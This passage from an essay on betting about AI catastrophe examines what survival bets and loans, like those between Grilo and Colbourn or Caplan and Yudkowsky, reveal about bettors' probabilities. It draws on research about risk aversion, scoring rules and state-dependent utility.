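This affects Grilo's side of the bet too. He chose 5% as his comparison because it was the average real return on global shares between 1900 and 2022. The 40% threshold is right for an optimist who would otherwise have spent or donated the €10,000 immediately. If the optimist would have bought shares instead, there is no threshold, because extinction would wipe out the shares too.

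Daniel Kokotajlo reaches the same conclusion from the pessimist's side in his post *How can I bet on short timelines*. When a reader suggested that he take $100 now and return $1,000 in 2035, Kokotajlo replied that he had already made a bet like this, but that it was "strictly inferior" to a cheap loan, on which he would owe perhaps $130. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, writing about AI and interest rates, likewise point out that people who think financial markets are wrong can "borrow cheaply today".

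### Comparing a bet with a real loan

Comparisons like this can easily go wrong because lenders usually quote interest rates without adjusting for inflation, while all four survival agreements adjust the repayment for it. A commenter on LessWrong did not account for this when he calculated that $100 borrowed at 6% would grow to $213.29 in thirteen years and concluded that Yudkowsky would owe a bank roughly as much as he owes Caplan. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200 in 2017 money, which will be about $294 in 2030 if inflation averages 3%. The bank loan would have been much cheaper, because at that rate of inflation its $213.29 would be worth only about $145 in 2017 money.

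For Colbourn's bets, the gap is wider. FRED's *Finance Rate on Personal Loans at Commercial Banks, 24 Month Loan* (2025) gives a rate of 11.14% for August 2025, or about 8% in real terms with inflation at 3%. Someone who borrowed €10,000 at that real rate on Grilo's dates would owe about €13,300 in 2024 money, compared with the €20,000 that Colbourn promised.

This is only a rough comparison. The figure is for two-year loans in the United States, so a borrower would have to renew the loan, possibly at a different rate. People also usually repay personal loans in installments, whereas a survival bet gives the pessimist the advantage of keeping the whole sum until the deadline.

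### Who can't borrow?

One reply to the loan objection is that banks won't lend pessimists as much as they want to borrow. Andy Jones, answering Kokotajlo, said that most lenders offer at most slightly more than the borrower can put up as collateral. He wrote that lenders see an individual as "just a big watery bag of counterparty risk". Balloon loans are especially risky because the lender may get nothing back if the borrower goes broke before the final payment is due. *Loans are bets on doom* notes that most balloon loans are mortgages on land, and that fewer banks have offered them since the 2008 financial crisis.

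Colbourn said he couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income. He had tried to mortgage a house he owned, and failed despite his other assets. But he could borrow against his cryptocurrency through Aave, an automated lending service where he already had a loan.

Aave charged him about 10% a year, and he worried that this might rise above 15%. Even at a constant 15%, a debt of €10,000 would have grown to only about €16,700 by January 2028. That is less than the €20,000 he promised in the bet, and inflation widens the gap. But a crypto loan ties up other assets as collateral, and he could have lost them if their price had crashed. He therefore had reasons to avoid the loan, but the bet was still an expensive alternative.

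Grilo argued that a pessimist should borrow from banks until the next loan would be as expensive as a bet, and then bet as well. The bet is then informative again, because someone who has run out of cheap loans gains from it only if their probability is above p*. So to interpret an accepted bet, we would need to know what other loans the pessimist could get, and bettors rarely publish this in detail.

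A bet can also bring publicity, which a bank loan can't. Sumner told Caplan that his objection would not matter if the purpose was to get two prominent thinkers to record their predictions in public. Colbourn said his main motive was to show how seriously he took the danger. If he was willing to pay extra interest to do that, the terms of his bets partly reflect how much he valued the publicity.

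### The pessimist has to spend the money

A pessimist who keeps enough money in reserve to repay the debt gains nothing from either a loan or a bet. To be sure of having €20,000 in January 2028, Colbourn would have had to set aside about €16,700 in June 2024, assuming his savings earned 5% a year. Grilo's €10,000 went to PauseAI, but Colbourn could have donated the €16,700 himself, which would have given PauseAI more money to try to prevent the catastrophe he expected.

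A pessimist has to spend more before the deadline to gain from the bet, and accept being poorer afterward if humanity survives. They can repay the debt from future earnings or from savings they would have kept in case they survived. Colbourn planned to keep about half of his wealth for the long term because he thought there was about a 50% chance of surviving the next five years. He could promise some of that money to Grilo without reducing what he spent during those years.

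In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger Zvi advises against taking on large debts, except mortgages. He argues that if you borrow money due in 2033 and intend to repay it, you have to start preparing now, so you haven't gained much. He also thinks that spending money early soon brings diminishing returns, and that people can live as if there were no tomorrow for a few weeks or months but not for years.

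### What does refusing a loan show?

Caplan ended his 2026 announcement by saying that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. He thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously.

The break-even formula can test this, because a loan is a survival bet with R = (1 + b)^T, where b is the real interest rate. At 8% over 3.67 years, R is 1.33, and someone whose r is 5% breaks even at a 10% probability of catastrophe by the deadline. A person who could get this loan and refuses it is therefore acting as if their probability were below 10%, which needs explaining if they say it is 50%.

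This may be because they have no good use for the money. Kokotajlo thought there was roughly a 50% chance of reaching a "point of no return" by 2030, after which money would be useless to him. But he wrote that he didn't need more money to continue his research, and that only a great deal more would let him do much more good. Someone in his position may value an extra dollar today less than one at the deadline, which makes r negative. At an r of −5%, the break-even probability for the same loan rises from 10% to 38%, so even a very worried person might sensibly refuse it.

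Social pressure is another possible reason. According to *You can't really bet on doom*, people who make strange financial decisions may lose the trust of colleagues and policymakers. This would be a problem for those trying to persuade others to take AI seriously. The post also points out that accepting money early is weak evidence of pessimism, since many people are bad at saving or care much more about the present than the future.

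Some worried researchers borrow a little. Kokotajlo has said that, because of his views, his family had not paid off its student loans, and that he financed a car for as long as possible instead of paying cash. He said he would accept a cheap $10,000 loan if offered one, but hadn't seriously looked for ways to borrow more. These decisions are consistent with a high probability of catastrophe, but a loan with a real interest rate below the borrower's r is worth keeping even if that probability is zero.

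## How does the size of the stake change the answer?

The break-even formula gives the same probability for a $100 bet and a $100,000 bet at the same odds, because it treats every dollar as equally valuable. But losing half their savings would hurt most people more than gaining the same sum would help them. Economists call this risk aversion, and although it hardly affects small bets, it can change what a large bet implies about the bettor's probability.

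### Why a worried person may refuse a large bet

Economists often model risk aversion with logarithmic utility, in which a 1% change in wealth matters equally to the rich and the poor. Suppose a pessimist has the same wealth now and at the deadline, and has no other reason to prefer money sooner. He receives a share x of his wealth and must repay 2x if humanity survives. His utility rises by ln(1 + x) when he gets the money, and falls by −ln(1 − 2x) if he has to repay. If his probability of catastrophe is p, he repays with probability 1 − p, so he breaks even at

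p* = 1 − ln(1 + x) / (−ln(1 − 2x)).

An equally rich optimist with the same kind of utility function pays x and gets back 2x. She gains if her probability of catastrophe is below 1 + ln(1 − x) / ln(1 + 2x).

| Sum first paid, as a share of wealth | Pessimist gains if p is above | Optimist gains if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 49% |
| 10% | 57% | 42% |
| 20% | 64% | 34% |
| 30% | 71% | 24% |
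| 40% | 79% | 13% |

For a small bet, both limits are close to the 50% that the ordinary formula gives. If the stake is 40% of the pessimist's wealth, he would have to hand over four fifths of his wealth if humanity survived, so he should refuse even if he puts the chance of catastrophe at 75%. Refusing a large bet therefore doesn't show that someone thinks catastrophe is unlikely. Larger stakes also make it harder to find two people who both want to bet. A pessimist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% and an optimist who puts it at 40% would both gain from betting a tenth of their wealth, but both would lose from betting a fifth.

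If the pessimist can choose the stake, we learn more from his choice than from a yes or no. His expected utility is highest when he stakes a fraction x = (2p − 1)/(4 − 2p) of his wealth, which is 7% if his probability p is 60%, 20% if it is 75%, and 36% if it is 90%. To infer his probability from his stake, we would have to know his wealth and how risk-averse he is.

We rarely know either. Colbourn told Grilo that he might be worth anything from $500,000 to $100 million in 2027, barring upheavals caused by AI. Colbourn has offered to take up to $250,000 in a survival bet. The break-even probability for that bet is 68% for someone with $1 million but only 52% for someone with $10 million.

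The break-even probability also depends on the pessimist's expected wealth. If he expects to be twice as rich by the deadline, repaying will hurt less, and the break-even probability for a bet of 20% of his present wealth falls from 64% to 18%. Colbourn expected his investments to more than double if humanity survived.

Risk aversion should matter less when the money goes to charity, because a large cause can use a second €10,000 about as well as the first. Grilo assumed that farm animal charities would do nearly as much good per euro in 2028 as in 2024, but Colbourn thought that a given sum would be worth far more than twice as much to PauseAI in 2024 as in 2028. Someone who believes that should accept Grilo's terms even if they are sure they will have to repay. Colbourn valued early donations more because he expected AGI soon, so his acceptance reflects his fears, but we can't infer a probability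 from it.

### Paying forecasters more can make their answers worse

Risk aversion also distorts answers under a scoring rule. A forecaster who reports 50% under Brier's rule gets the same payment whether or not the event happens. The further the report is from 50%, the more the two possible payments differ. A risk-averse forecaster will give up a little average pay to narrow this gap, and so reports a probability closer to 50% than they believe.

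Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, proved that this happens under all the common proper scoring rules, and then measured it. They ran their experiment in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, partly because they could afford payments there that were large by local standards. The 301 participants, all current or former university students, judged the probabilities of 30 events involving the roll of two ten-sided dice. Because the events were dice rolls, the experimenters knew the true probabilities, which ranged from 3% to 90%.

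Participants reported probabilities indirectly, by choosing from a table of 149 pairs of payments, each corresponding to a report under Brier's rule. The pair for 20% paid 1,440 CFA francs if the event happened and 3,840 if it did not. The pair for 50% paid 3,000 either way. The experimenters then picked one of the 30 events at random, rolled the dice and paid everyone according to their choice for that event.

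The control group could earn at most 4,000 francs, or about $9. A second group could earn ten times as much, slightly more than a new graduate's average monthly salary. A third group saw the same large payments but knew they were imaginary and that everyone would get a flat 3,000 francs. The other four groups had either a bonus that depended on the event or a chance to bet on it.

Armantier and Treich fitted a curve to each group's answers. Its slope, measured where reports equal true probabilities, would be 1 if people always reported accurately and 0 if they ignored the probabilities. The last column below shows the reported probability that the curve predicts for an event with a true probability of 80%. All the figures are for the simplest events, such as rolling a number between 1 and 25 out of 100.

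| Group | Slope | Report for a true 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.74 | 74% |
| Ten times the pay | 0.29 | 61% |
| Imaginary pay | 0.90 | 78% |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs if the event happens | 0.62 | 69% |
| Bonus of 8,000 francs if the event happens | 0.52 | 64% |
| Chance to bet on the event at double the stake | 0.54 | 69% |
| Chance to bet on the event at four times the stake | 0.50 | 64% |

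Higher pay made the answers much less accurate, especially for unlikely events. For a true probability of 5%, the curves give 13% in the control group and 35% at ten times the pay, but only 7% when the pay was imaginary. The group with imaginary pay was less biased but more careless. On average, its members put neighboring events in the wrong order 1.7 times in the simplest series of ten, compared with 1.1 in the control group.

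Higher pay doesn't necessarily have this effect. It makes forecasters richer whatever happens, and so more willing to take risks, but it also puts more money at risk. In theory the two can cancel out, and for some people higher pay would even reduce the bias. The participants in Ouagadougou became more cautious as the sums grew. Someone designing a reward for forecasts can't know in advance how the forecasters will react.

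The bias also grew when the probabilities were harder to work out. In the control group, the slope fell from 0.74 to 0.49 when participants had to judge the sum of the two dice. Risk aversion alone can't explain this, because the payments were the same. The probability of an AI catastrophe is far harder to judge than the sum of two dice, so the bias could be larger. For a disaster that left people alive to collect, the bias would pull very high and very low estimates toward each other, making forecasters seem to disagree less than they do.

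### When the forecaster already has money at stake

A forecaster may also gain or lose money from the event itself. Suppose you will receive a bonus if it happens. You will be richer in that case, so an extra franc will be worth less to you than if it doesn't happen. You can shift some of your reward to the other outcome by reporting a lower probability.

With a bonus of 2,000 francs, the theory predicted that people would overstate true probabilities below 25% and understate those above it, but the dividing line was at about 43%. With a bonus of 8,000 francs, the theory predicted that they would understate every probability, but the line fell only to 39%. The bonus lowered the probabilities people reported for likely events, but by less than the theory predicted.

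A chance to bet on the event could make people's forecasts independent of their beliefs. The last two groups received 2,000 francs and could bet any part of it. If a winning bet paid double the stake, in theory everyone who bet some of the money but not all of it should report exactly 50%, whatever they believed. If it paid four times the stake, they should all report 25%. They would use the bet to act on their beliefs and the forecast to insure themselves against losing the bet. The participants did this only in part. They bet more on likely events and gave lower forecasts for them than the control group did, but their reports still rose with the true probability.

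AI researchers may have much larger outside stakes. A researcher who owns shares in an AI company would lose money if AI stocks crashed. If they are also risk-averse, a scoring rule gives them a reason to overstate the chance of a crash, because that would pay them more when their shares fall. Armantier and Treich expect that outside stakes will usually be far larger than any payment for a forecast, and that the payer won't know about them.

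### Paying in lottery tickets

Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, proved that no formula with fixed money payments can reveal every forecaster's belief regardless of how cautious they are. The payment can depend only on the report and on what happened, but the forecaster's belief and attitude to risk are both unknown.

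The usual remedy is to pay in lottery tickets, an idea that Schlag and van der Weele trace to a 1961 paper by the statistician Cedric Smith. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, developed a general version. The forecaster reports a probability q. Once the outcome is known, the experimenter calculates Brier's penalty, (1 − q)² if the event happened and q² if it did not, and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The forecaster wins a fixed prize if the penalty is smaller than the random number. Someone who believes p therefore wins with probability

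1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²,

which is highest at q = p. Because the forecaster gets either the prize or nothing, no intermediate payment is available as a safe choice. Anyone who prefers the prize to nothing should simply maximize their chance of winning, however much they dislike risk.

Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, give an example in which reports earn lottery tickets for a $50 prize. Someone who reports 30% has a 51% chance of winning if the event happens and a 91% chance if it doesn't. If the same scoring rule paid money directly, a moderately risk-averse person who believes the probability is 30% would do best to report 34%. They found that paying in tickets shifted reports in the direction they would expect if tickets removed this bias. Hossain and Okui also got more accurate reports of known probabilities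 with tickets than with money.

But the method may work only if people don't look closely at the payments. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students in Pittsburgh the probability that a red urn had been selected rather than a blue one, then asked them to report the chance that it was red, so the correct answer was the number they had just heard. All the students learned that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning $8, and one group also saw exactly how each report would change their chances.

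In that group, 41.5% of the reports were wrong, by an average of almost 17 percentage points. Among students who didn't see the numbers, only 21.7% of the reports were wrong. Seeing the numbers made students more likely to move their reports toward 50%. A third group got a calculator that combined the two chances of winning into one, and 32.5% of its reports were wrong. Another group learned the chances only from feedback after each round, and its error rate rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

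The reason seems to be that a wrong report lowers the chance of winning so little. Suppose the true probability of red is 80%. A student who reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. Reporting 70% lowers the first chance by five points, to 91%, and raises the second by fifteen, to 51%. That trade looks attractive, but it reduces the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%. Students who disliked risk were no more likely to do this than others, so the bias is not caused by risk aversion, the problem that paying in lottery tickets is supposed to remove.

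The weak penalty is a serious problem for small probabilities. A forecaster who believes the chance of catastrophe is 1% but reports 11% lowers their chance of winning by only one percentage point. The payment hardly distinguishes between those two beliefs, let alone between one in a thousand and Grilo's one in ten million.

Simply asking people what they believe may work as well as paying them. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared lottery payments with unpaid answers online. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, people found the paid method harder and took longer over it, yet made larger errors. Even participants who were good with numbers did badly.

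Lottery tickets also don't solve two problems with forecasts of catastrophe. First, a ticket is as worthless as cash after extinction. Second, Hossain and Okui concede that their rule fails if the forecaster has a personal stake in the event and the experimenter can't observe that stake. They cite a 1995 proof by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that every scoring rule fails in that case unless the experimenter knows the forecaster's utility completely.

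We also can't easily convert a survival bet into tickets. The pessimist could receive a 10% chance of winning a prize now and accept a 20% chance of having to pay the same sum later. The number of tickets would no longer affect the break-even probability, but the size of the prize would. With logarithmic utility and a prize worth a fifth of the pessimist's wealth, the break-even probability is 59% instead of 50%. The parties would need a small prize to avoid this distortion, and the bet would then have the same problems as other small bets.

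### What small bets measure

If the stakes are small, risk aversion hardly matters, but other motives easily outweigh the money. In his 2026 bet with Caplan, Colbourn received $250 and promised $500. If he values money equally now and later, he breaks even at a 50% probability of catastrophe. If the publicity is also worth $100 to him, he gains $350 at the start, and the break-even probability drops to 30%. In his €10,000 bet with Grilo, publicity worth €100 would have moved the break-even probability by only half a percentage point.

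Losing may also damage a pessimist's credibility. In a LessWrong discussion of the 2017 bet, one commenter predicted that people would treat Yudkowsky's loss as a defeat for everyone who warns about AI, much as they remember the biologist Paul Ehrlich for losing a bet about resource prices. If losing would do $100 worth of damage to Colbourn's reputation, the break-even probability of the $250 bet rises from 50% to 58%, before counting the benefit of publicity. Nobody knows the value of the publicity or the reputational damage to within $100, so we can learn very little about anyone's probability from a bet of this size.

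Some people also enjoy betting. For someone with a good income, $100 is a reasonable price for an evening's entertainment, and they can keep talking about a bet on the end of the world throughout its thirteen-year term.

### Will the pessimist pay?

Raising the stakes makes these motives less important, but then the optimist has to worry about getting the money back. Colbourn had offered on X to bet up to $250,000, but when Grilo proposed his bet almost a year later, only one person had accepted, for about $30. At the upper limit, Colbourn would owe $500,000, and an optimist would have to trust a near stranger to pay it years later.

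Let d be the default risk, the chance that the pessimist doesn't repay although the world has survived. The optimist now gains only if

(1 − p)(1 − d)R > (1 + r)^T.

Grilo calculated that he needed to expect to receive at least 60% of the repayment, given a repayment multiple of 2 and a comparison rate of 5% a year. He expected to realize 90% of the bet's potential benefits, and went ahead.

| Default risk | Grilo gains if his probability of catastrophe is below |
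|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 40% | about 0% |

If Grilo saw a 10% chance that Colbourn would default, his willingness to bet implies a probability of catastrophe below 34% instead of below 40%. Without his published estimate, we would know only that he saw at least a 60% chance that the world would survive and Colbourn would pay. Refusals are even harder to interpret, because even someone who saw no chance of catastrophe by 2028 should have refused these terms if they saw more than a 40% chance that Colbourn wouldn't pay.

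Default risk may also be highest for the most sincere pessimists. One commenter on Grilo's post argued that someone who is almost sure the world will end should spend everything on preventing it, and worry about debts and reputation only in the unlikely case that humanity survives. He thought that if he were that sure himself, it would be irrational for anyone to trust him with such a bet. Colbourn disagreed, saying that burning the commons for short-term gain was the attitude that had caused the danger from AI, and that he would keep his word even if he thought doom was over 90% likely.

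A pessimist might also default for unselfish reasons. In January 2028, Colbourn could decide that AI was still dangerous enough for the €20,000 to do more good at PauseAI than at an animal charity. Grilo had considered this, but he expected the risk to look much the same then as in 2024, so he thought Colbourn would be no more worried than when he made the promise. He also found Colbourn's altruism reassuring.

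### Collateral, escrow and the gift deed

Lenders usually ask for collateral in case the borrower defaults. One reader offered Colbourn between $1,000 and $10,000 if the debt was secured on something like a building. Colbourn owned a rental house and was willing to sell it to pay if necessary, but someone who had consulted a lawyer had told him that a court wouldn't enforce such a contract.

Another forum user warned that a court might regard the agreement as an unenforceable gambling debt. If it didn't, the agreement might count as a home loan, because human extinction would in practice release any borrower from a debt. It would then have to meet mortgage lending rules, and the implied interest rate might be illegally high. Even a valid claim on a house can be worth little until the owner sells, because other lenders may have to be repaid first and some places make it hard to force a sale.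 The user advised both parties to consult a lawyer where Colbourn lived.

A house would otherwise suit a survival bet well, because the pessimist can live in it or rent it out until the deadline. Cash held by a third party in escrow until then is a much worse choice. Yudkowsky pointed out to Colbourn on X that a pessimist who locks away the whole repayment gains nothing from the bet.

Colbourn also considered a smart contract, a program that would hold cryptocurrency and pay it out automatically. Both sides would have to trust the program, and the deposit would have to be much larger than the debt in case the cryptocurrency's price crashed. To guarantee $500,000 against a fall of half, he would have to deposit $1 million. He preferred to rely on his public reputation, which he said was worth more to him than the sums involved, but he recognized that strangers might not accept that.

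The gift deed was meant to avoid the law on wagers, since on paper neither side was betting. bruce thought doubts about enforceability were discouraging similar deals. Even so, bruce chose this form because it was easy to arrange, and warned that another form might be more enforceable. No court seems to have ruled on the deed. According to bruce, Colbourn wanted further agreements of between $10,000 and $250,000, preferably lasting about five years.

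Payment through charities makes trust easier, as Colbourn noted. The optimist has already given the money away, so if the pessimist defaults, the optimist loses a future donation, not savings they may need. Grilo said the bet felt like making a large donation, which he was used to, and that this helped him justify it to his family. An optimist who pays this way may also accept more default risk than someone betting their own retirement savings.

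### Should people bet to show that they are worried?

Some readers of Grilo's announcement objected to Colbourn's use of the bet to show his concern. One thought it slightly harmful to make a bet that loses money on average, present it as a judgment about the facts, and hope to make up the loss in publicity for a cause. He pointed to the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who bet in 2023 that bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days and later conceded the bet. Another reader agreed that such bets make it harder to use betting to learn what people believe. The first critic still credited Colbourn with being unusually open about his motive.

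Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money, because he might never have to repay and he hoped for good returns on his investments. But he also said the bet would be a success if the attention persuaded even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did. When a reader suggested that a smaller sum might have been enough, he replied that Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a small bet, and that people would notice only a significant amount.

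He had also hoped to bet against an "effective accelerationist", someone who wants AI development to go faster, because a bet with an ally who merely thinks the risk is smaller sends a weaker message. This preference had nothing to do with the financial terms, since the money would be worth the same from either opponent.

The critics are right that publicity makes the terms less informative. If humanity survives, Colbourn will owe Grilo at least €3,300 more than he would have owed on a loan against his cryptocurrency, even at 15% interest a year. That extra cost is good evidence that he really cares about the danger. But someone who put the risk at 5% could also think it worth paying €3,300 to get many people to discuss it. The more a pessimist values publicity, the worse the terms he will accept at any given probability, and the less we can infer from them about the probability he believes.

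## How does the prospect of dying change the answer?

Risk aversion and a wish for publicity can distort any bet. A bet on catastrophe has a further problem, because the catastrophe would change how much money is worth to the bettor. Economists call this state-dependent utility.

The standard example comes from letters between the game theorist Robert Aumann and the statistician Leonard Savage. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) works through several versions of it. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants to know what Mr. Smith, a surgeon, really thinks of her chances, which he puts at 50%. A decision theorist tries to discover this by letting him bet on the outcome.

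Say Mr. Smith believes his wife has a 50% chance of living. If he would enjoy money half as much without her, a ticket that pays $100 if she dies is worth half as much to him as one that pays $100 if she lives. His bets then suggest that he gives her a two in three chance of living. If he would be too devastated by her death to care about money, he won't pay anything for the ticket that pays if she dies, and his bets suggest that he is certain she will live.

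Her death might also make him more cautious with money. In Baccelli's version of this case, if the prize is $100, Mr. Smith would rather bet on an event with a probability of 10%, in which she lives, than on her death, which has a probability of 50%. But if the prize is $9, he prefers to bet on her death, so the size of the prize determines which event he seems to think more likely.

### Why choices can't separate belief from value

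When Mr. Smith compares two tickets, he multiplies the probability of each outcome by what the money would be worth to him in that outcome. His choice shows an observer only which product is larger. If we assume he thinks an outcome is half as likely but values money in it twice as much, we predict the same choices.

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, illustrates this with a woman whose husband is paralyzed but may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. If money would be worth twice as much to her if he recovers, her indifference implies 82%, and if it would be worth nine times as much, 50%.

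Observing more bets wouldn't help. Even if we knew how she would choose between every possible pair of bets, we could explain all her choices with any belief that gives both outcomes some chance, as long as we adjusted how much she values money in each outcome. Economists call this the identification problem. Savage, whose theory of probability avoids the problem by assumption, wrote to Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

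According to Baccelli, the only safe conclusion about a person's beliefs is that if they care what they would receive in some outcome, they must think that outcome possible. A bet that pays after human extinction can't show even that a person thinks extinction is possible, because nobody cares what they would receive then.

### Fair odds in two currencies

In 1990, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane argued that a person's betting odds can obey the laws of probability and still differ from the person's degrees of belief. Their argument uses two currencies, and a simplified version follows.

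Suppose a trader knows that a dollar will buy 100 yen if a certain event happens and 150 yen if it doesn't. She is equally happy with a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. In dollars, her fair odds imply a 50% probability that the event happens. But the first ticket would pay the equivalent of 100 yen and the second 150 yen, so in yen her fair odds imply 60%.

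Both sets of odds obey the laws of probability. Nobody can make a certain profit by betting against her in both currencies, because the exchange rate accounts for the difference. But she can't believe the event's probability is both 50% and 60%. To find out which she believes, we would have to know which currency is worth the same to her whether or not the event happens. Perhaps neither is, in which case she may believe a different probability.

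### When the forecaster has other stakes

De Finetti thought that small payments would make a forecaster's attitude to risk unimportant. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that the rest of the forecaster's wealth must also be independent of the event.

Suppose a researcher has $200,000 but would have only $100,000 after an AI disaster that crashed the stock market and left people alive. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to her after the disaster. If she thinks the disaster has a 20% chance of happening, she will pay up to 33 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it does. The price of a smaller ticket would overstate her probability just as much, because she will pay up to a third of a cent for one that pays a cent.

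In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, later reprinted by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), Kadane and Winkler then compared scoring rules with two other ways of measuring a belief. With lotteries, the expert compares a prize that depends on the event with the same prize at a known probability. With a promissory note, the expert names a fair price for a note that pays a fixed sum if the event happens.

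| Method | Expert's utility is linear in money | Nonlinear utility, no other stake in the event | Nonlinear utility and another stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | Correct | Correct | Can be wrong |
| Scoring rule | Correct | Correct only as payments approach zero | Can be wrong |
| Promissory note | Correct | Correct only as payments approach zero | Can be wrong |

They found particularly extreme results in a market at equilibrium, where people have traded until nobody wants to buy or sell any more. Everyone then values one more ticket at the market price, so inferring people's beliefs from these valuations would give the same probability for everyone, however much they disagreed.

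A survival bet is a kind of promissory note that the optimist buys from the pessimist, so its price depends on what else survival would bring each of them.

### What is a dollar worth if you survive?

In a survival bet nobody pays anything after the catastrophe, so the value of money then doesn't matter. But we do need to know what a dollar will be worth to the bettor at the deadline, if they are alive, compared with a dollar today.

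In the original break-even formula, r covered every reason for preferring money now. Let r now stand only for the return on ordinary investments, and let λ (lambda) be the value of a dollar at the deadline, if the bettor is alive, relative to a dollar now, after allowing for that return. If λ is 0.8, repaying $100 hurts only as much as repaying $80 would have under the original formula. The pessimist gains on average if

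(1 + r)^T > (1 − p)Rλ,

so the break-even probability becomes

p* = 1 − (1 + r)^T / (Rλ).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula. The table shows what happens to two of the recorded bets as λ changes.

| λ | Break-even probability, Grilo–Colbourn, r = 5% | Break-even probability, Caplan–Yudkowsky, r = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 57% |
| 1.2 | 50% | 46% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 19% |
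| 0.7 | 15% | 8% |
| 0.6 | about 0% | below zero |

If Colbourn's λ was 0.6, he could accept Grilo's terms without thinking extinction at all likely. A λ this low doesn't require unusual preferences, because repaying matters less to people who expect to be richer. With logarithmic utility, a pessimist who expects to be g times as rich at the deadline if humanity survives has a break-even probability of 1 − g/R for a small bet. When R is 2, that probability is 50% if the pessimist's wealth stays the same, 25% if it grows by half, and zero if it doubles. A doubling over the term of Grilo's bet corresponds to a λ of 0.6, and Colbourn expected his investments to more than double in that time.

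This is a particular problem for bets about AI, because people who expect AI to be very powerful often think it could either kill them or make them rich. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% and expects no change in wealth otherwise could promise to repay ten times the original sum. So could someone who sees no chance of catastrophe and expects AI to make them ten times richer, as an employee with shares in an AI company might reasonably hope.

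AI could also make the bettor poorer. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI if they survive will need money more at the deadline than now. If they expect to have half their present wealth by then, the break-even probability rises to 75%, so they should refuse the pessimist's side of a double-or-nothing survival bet even if they think catastrophe is 70% likely.

People can also prefer money now for reasons unrelated to wealth. A parent may want to take the children on a trip before they leave home, and twice the money in 2030 wouldn't buy the same thing. One reader of Grilo's announcement imagined a pessimist who thought no donation could prevent the catastrophe and just wanted a holiday before the end. The formula already accounts for the chance that the pessimist will die before the deadline, so λ should measure only how much they would miss the money if they lived.

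A pessimist who has already acted on their fears may have a high λ. If they have spent most of their savings on travel, another trip adds less to their happiness now, and repaying a debt in 2030 would hurt more. They could have good reason to refuse a survival bet even if they are more worried than someone who accepts it.

### Money that might prevent the catastrophe

Colbourn wanted the money for PauseAI. He thought early donations to it would do far more than twice as much good as late ones, which puts his λ below 0.6 and his break-even probability below zero.

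A donor can reach this position without thinking the risk is high. Suppose a donor believes €10,000 would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. That would save eight lives on average, since about eight billion people are alive. Suppose also that the donor could save a life in some other way for €5,000. Repaying €20,000 would then mean saving four fewer lives, so the donor should accept Grilo's terms even if certain to repay. The donor must think the risk is at least one in a billion, because otherwise the donation couldn't lower it by that much. Above that minimum, the donor's estimate could be 1% or 90%.

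If a pessimist gives the money to prevention, the bet mainly shows how much they think the money can achieve. When one reader called the bet a sure loss for Colbourn, another replied that if the money proved decisive in preventing doom, that would be worth far more to him than the repayment. That is a good reason to bet, but also to donate one's own savings, and we can infer little from it about the size of the risk.

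Decision theorists have often seen such influence over events as helpful, because what people sacrifice to change an outcome is evidence of how much they care about it. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) describes the prevailing view that we can solve the identification problem only if the decision-maker can influence the outcome. He argues that we can solve it without such influence. For bets like Colbourn's, influence adds another unknown, because we would have to know how much he thinks €10,000 reduces the risk before we could learn anything from his willingness to borrow it.

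### Dying before the deadline

A bettor may also die of something unrelated to AI. Soon after Yudkowsky proposed his apocalypse bet in 2007, a reader objected that an old man who didn't care about his heirs could take the pessimist's side just to have more money to spend. If he died before the bet came due, he would never have to repay.

Let m be the chance that the pessimist dies before the deadline if humanity survives. If death cancels the debt, the pessimist repays with probability (1 − p)(1 − m). This has the same effect on the break-even probability as setting λ to 1 − m. The table assumes that the pessimist has the same chance of dying each year and has no other reason to value money differently.

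| Yearly chance of dying | Roughly typical in a rich country at age | Break-even probability on Grilo's terms, r = 5% | Break-even probability on Caplan's 2017 terms, r = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 40 | 40% | 34% |
| 2% | 70 | 36% | 16% |
| 10% | late 80s | 12% | below zero |

The chance of dying before the bet ends hardly matters for a 40-year-old making a four-year bet, but it matters a great deal for an old or seriously ill person making a thirteen-year bet, who might gain from it even with no opinion about AI.

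The size of the catastrophe risk also matters. If the risk of human extinction is one in ten million a year, as Grilo thought, a typical 40-year-old is about 20,000 times more likely to die of ordinary causes, so the error from even a small mistake about the bettor's health would be larger than the risk we are trying to measure. Hubinger said the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10%. A 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year, which is five times the ordinary risk of dying at 40 but only half the risk at 70.

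With an heirs clause like the one in Grilo's bet, the debt is still owed if the bettor dies. This protects Grilo, and it makes the bet more informative if Colbourn cares about his heirs' money as much as his own.

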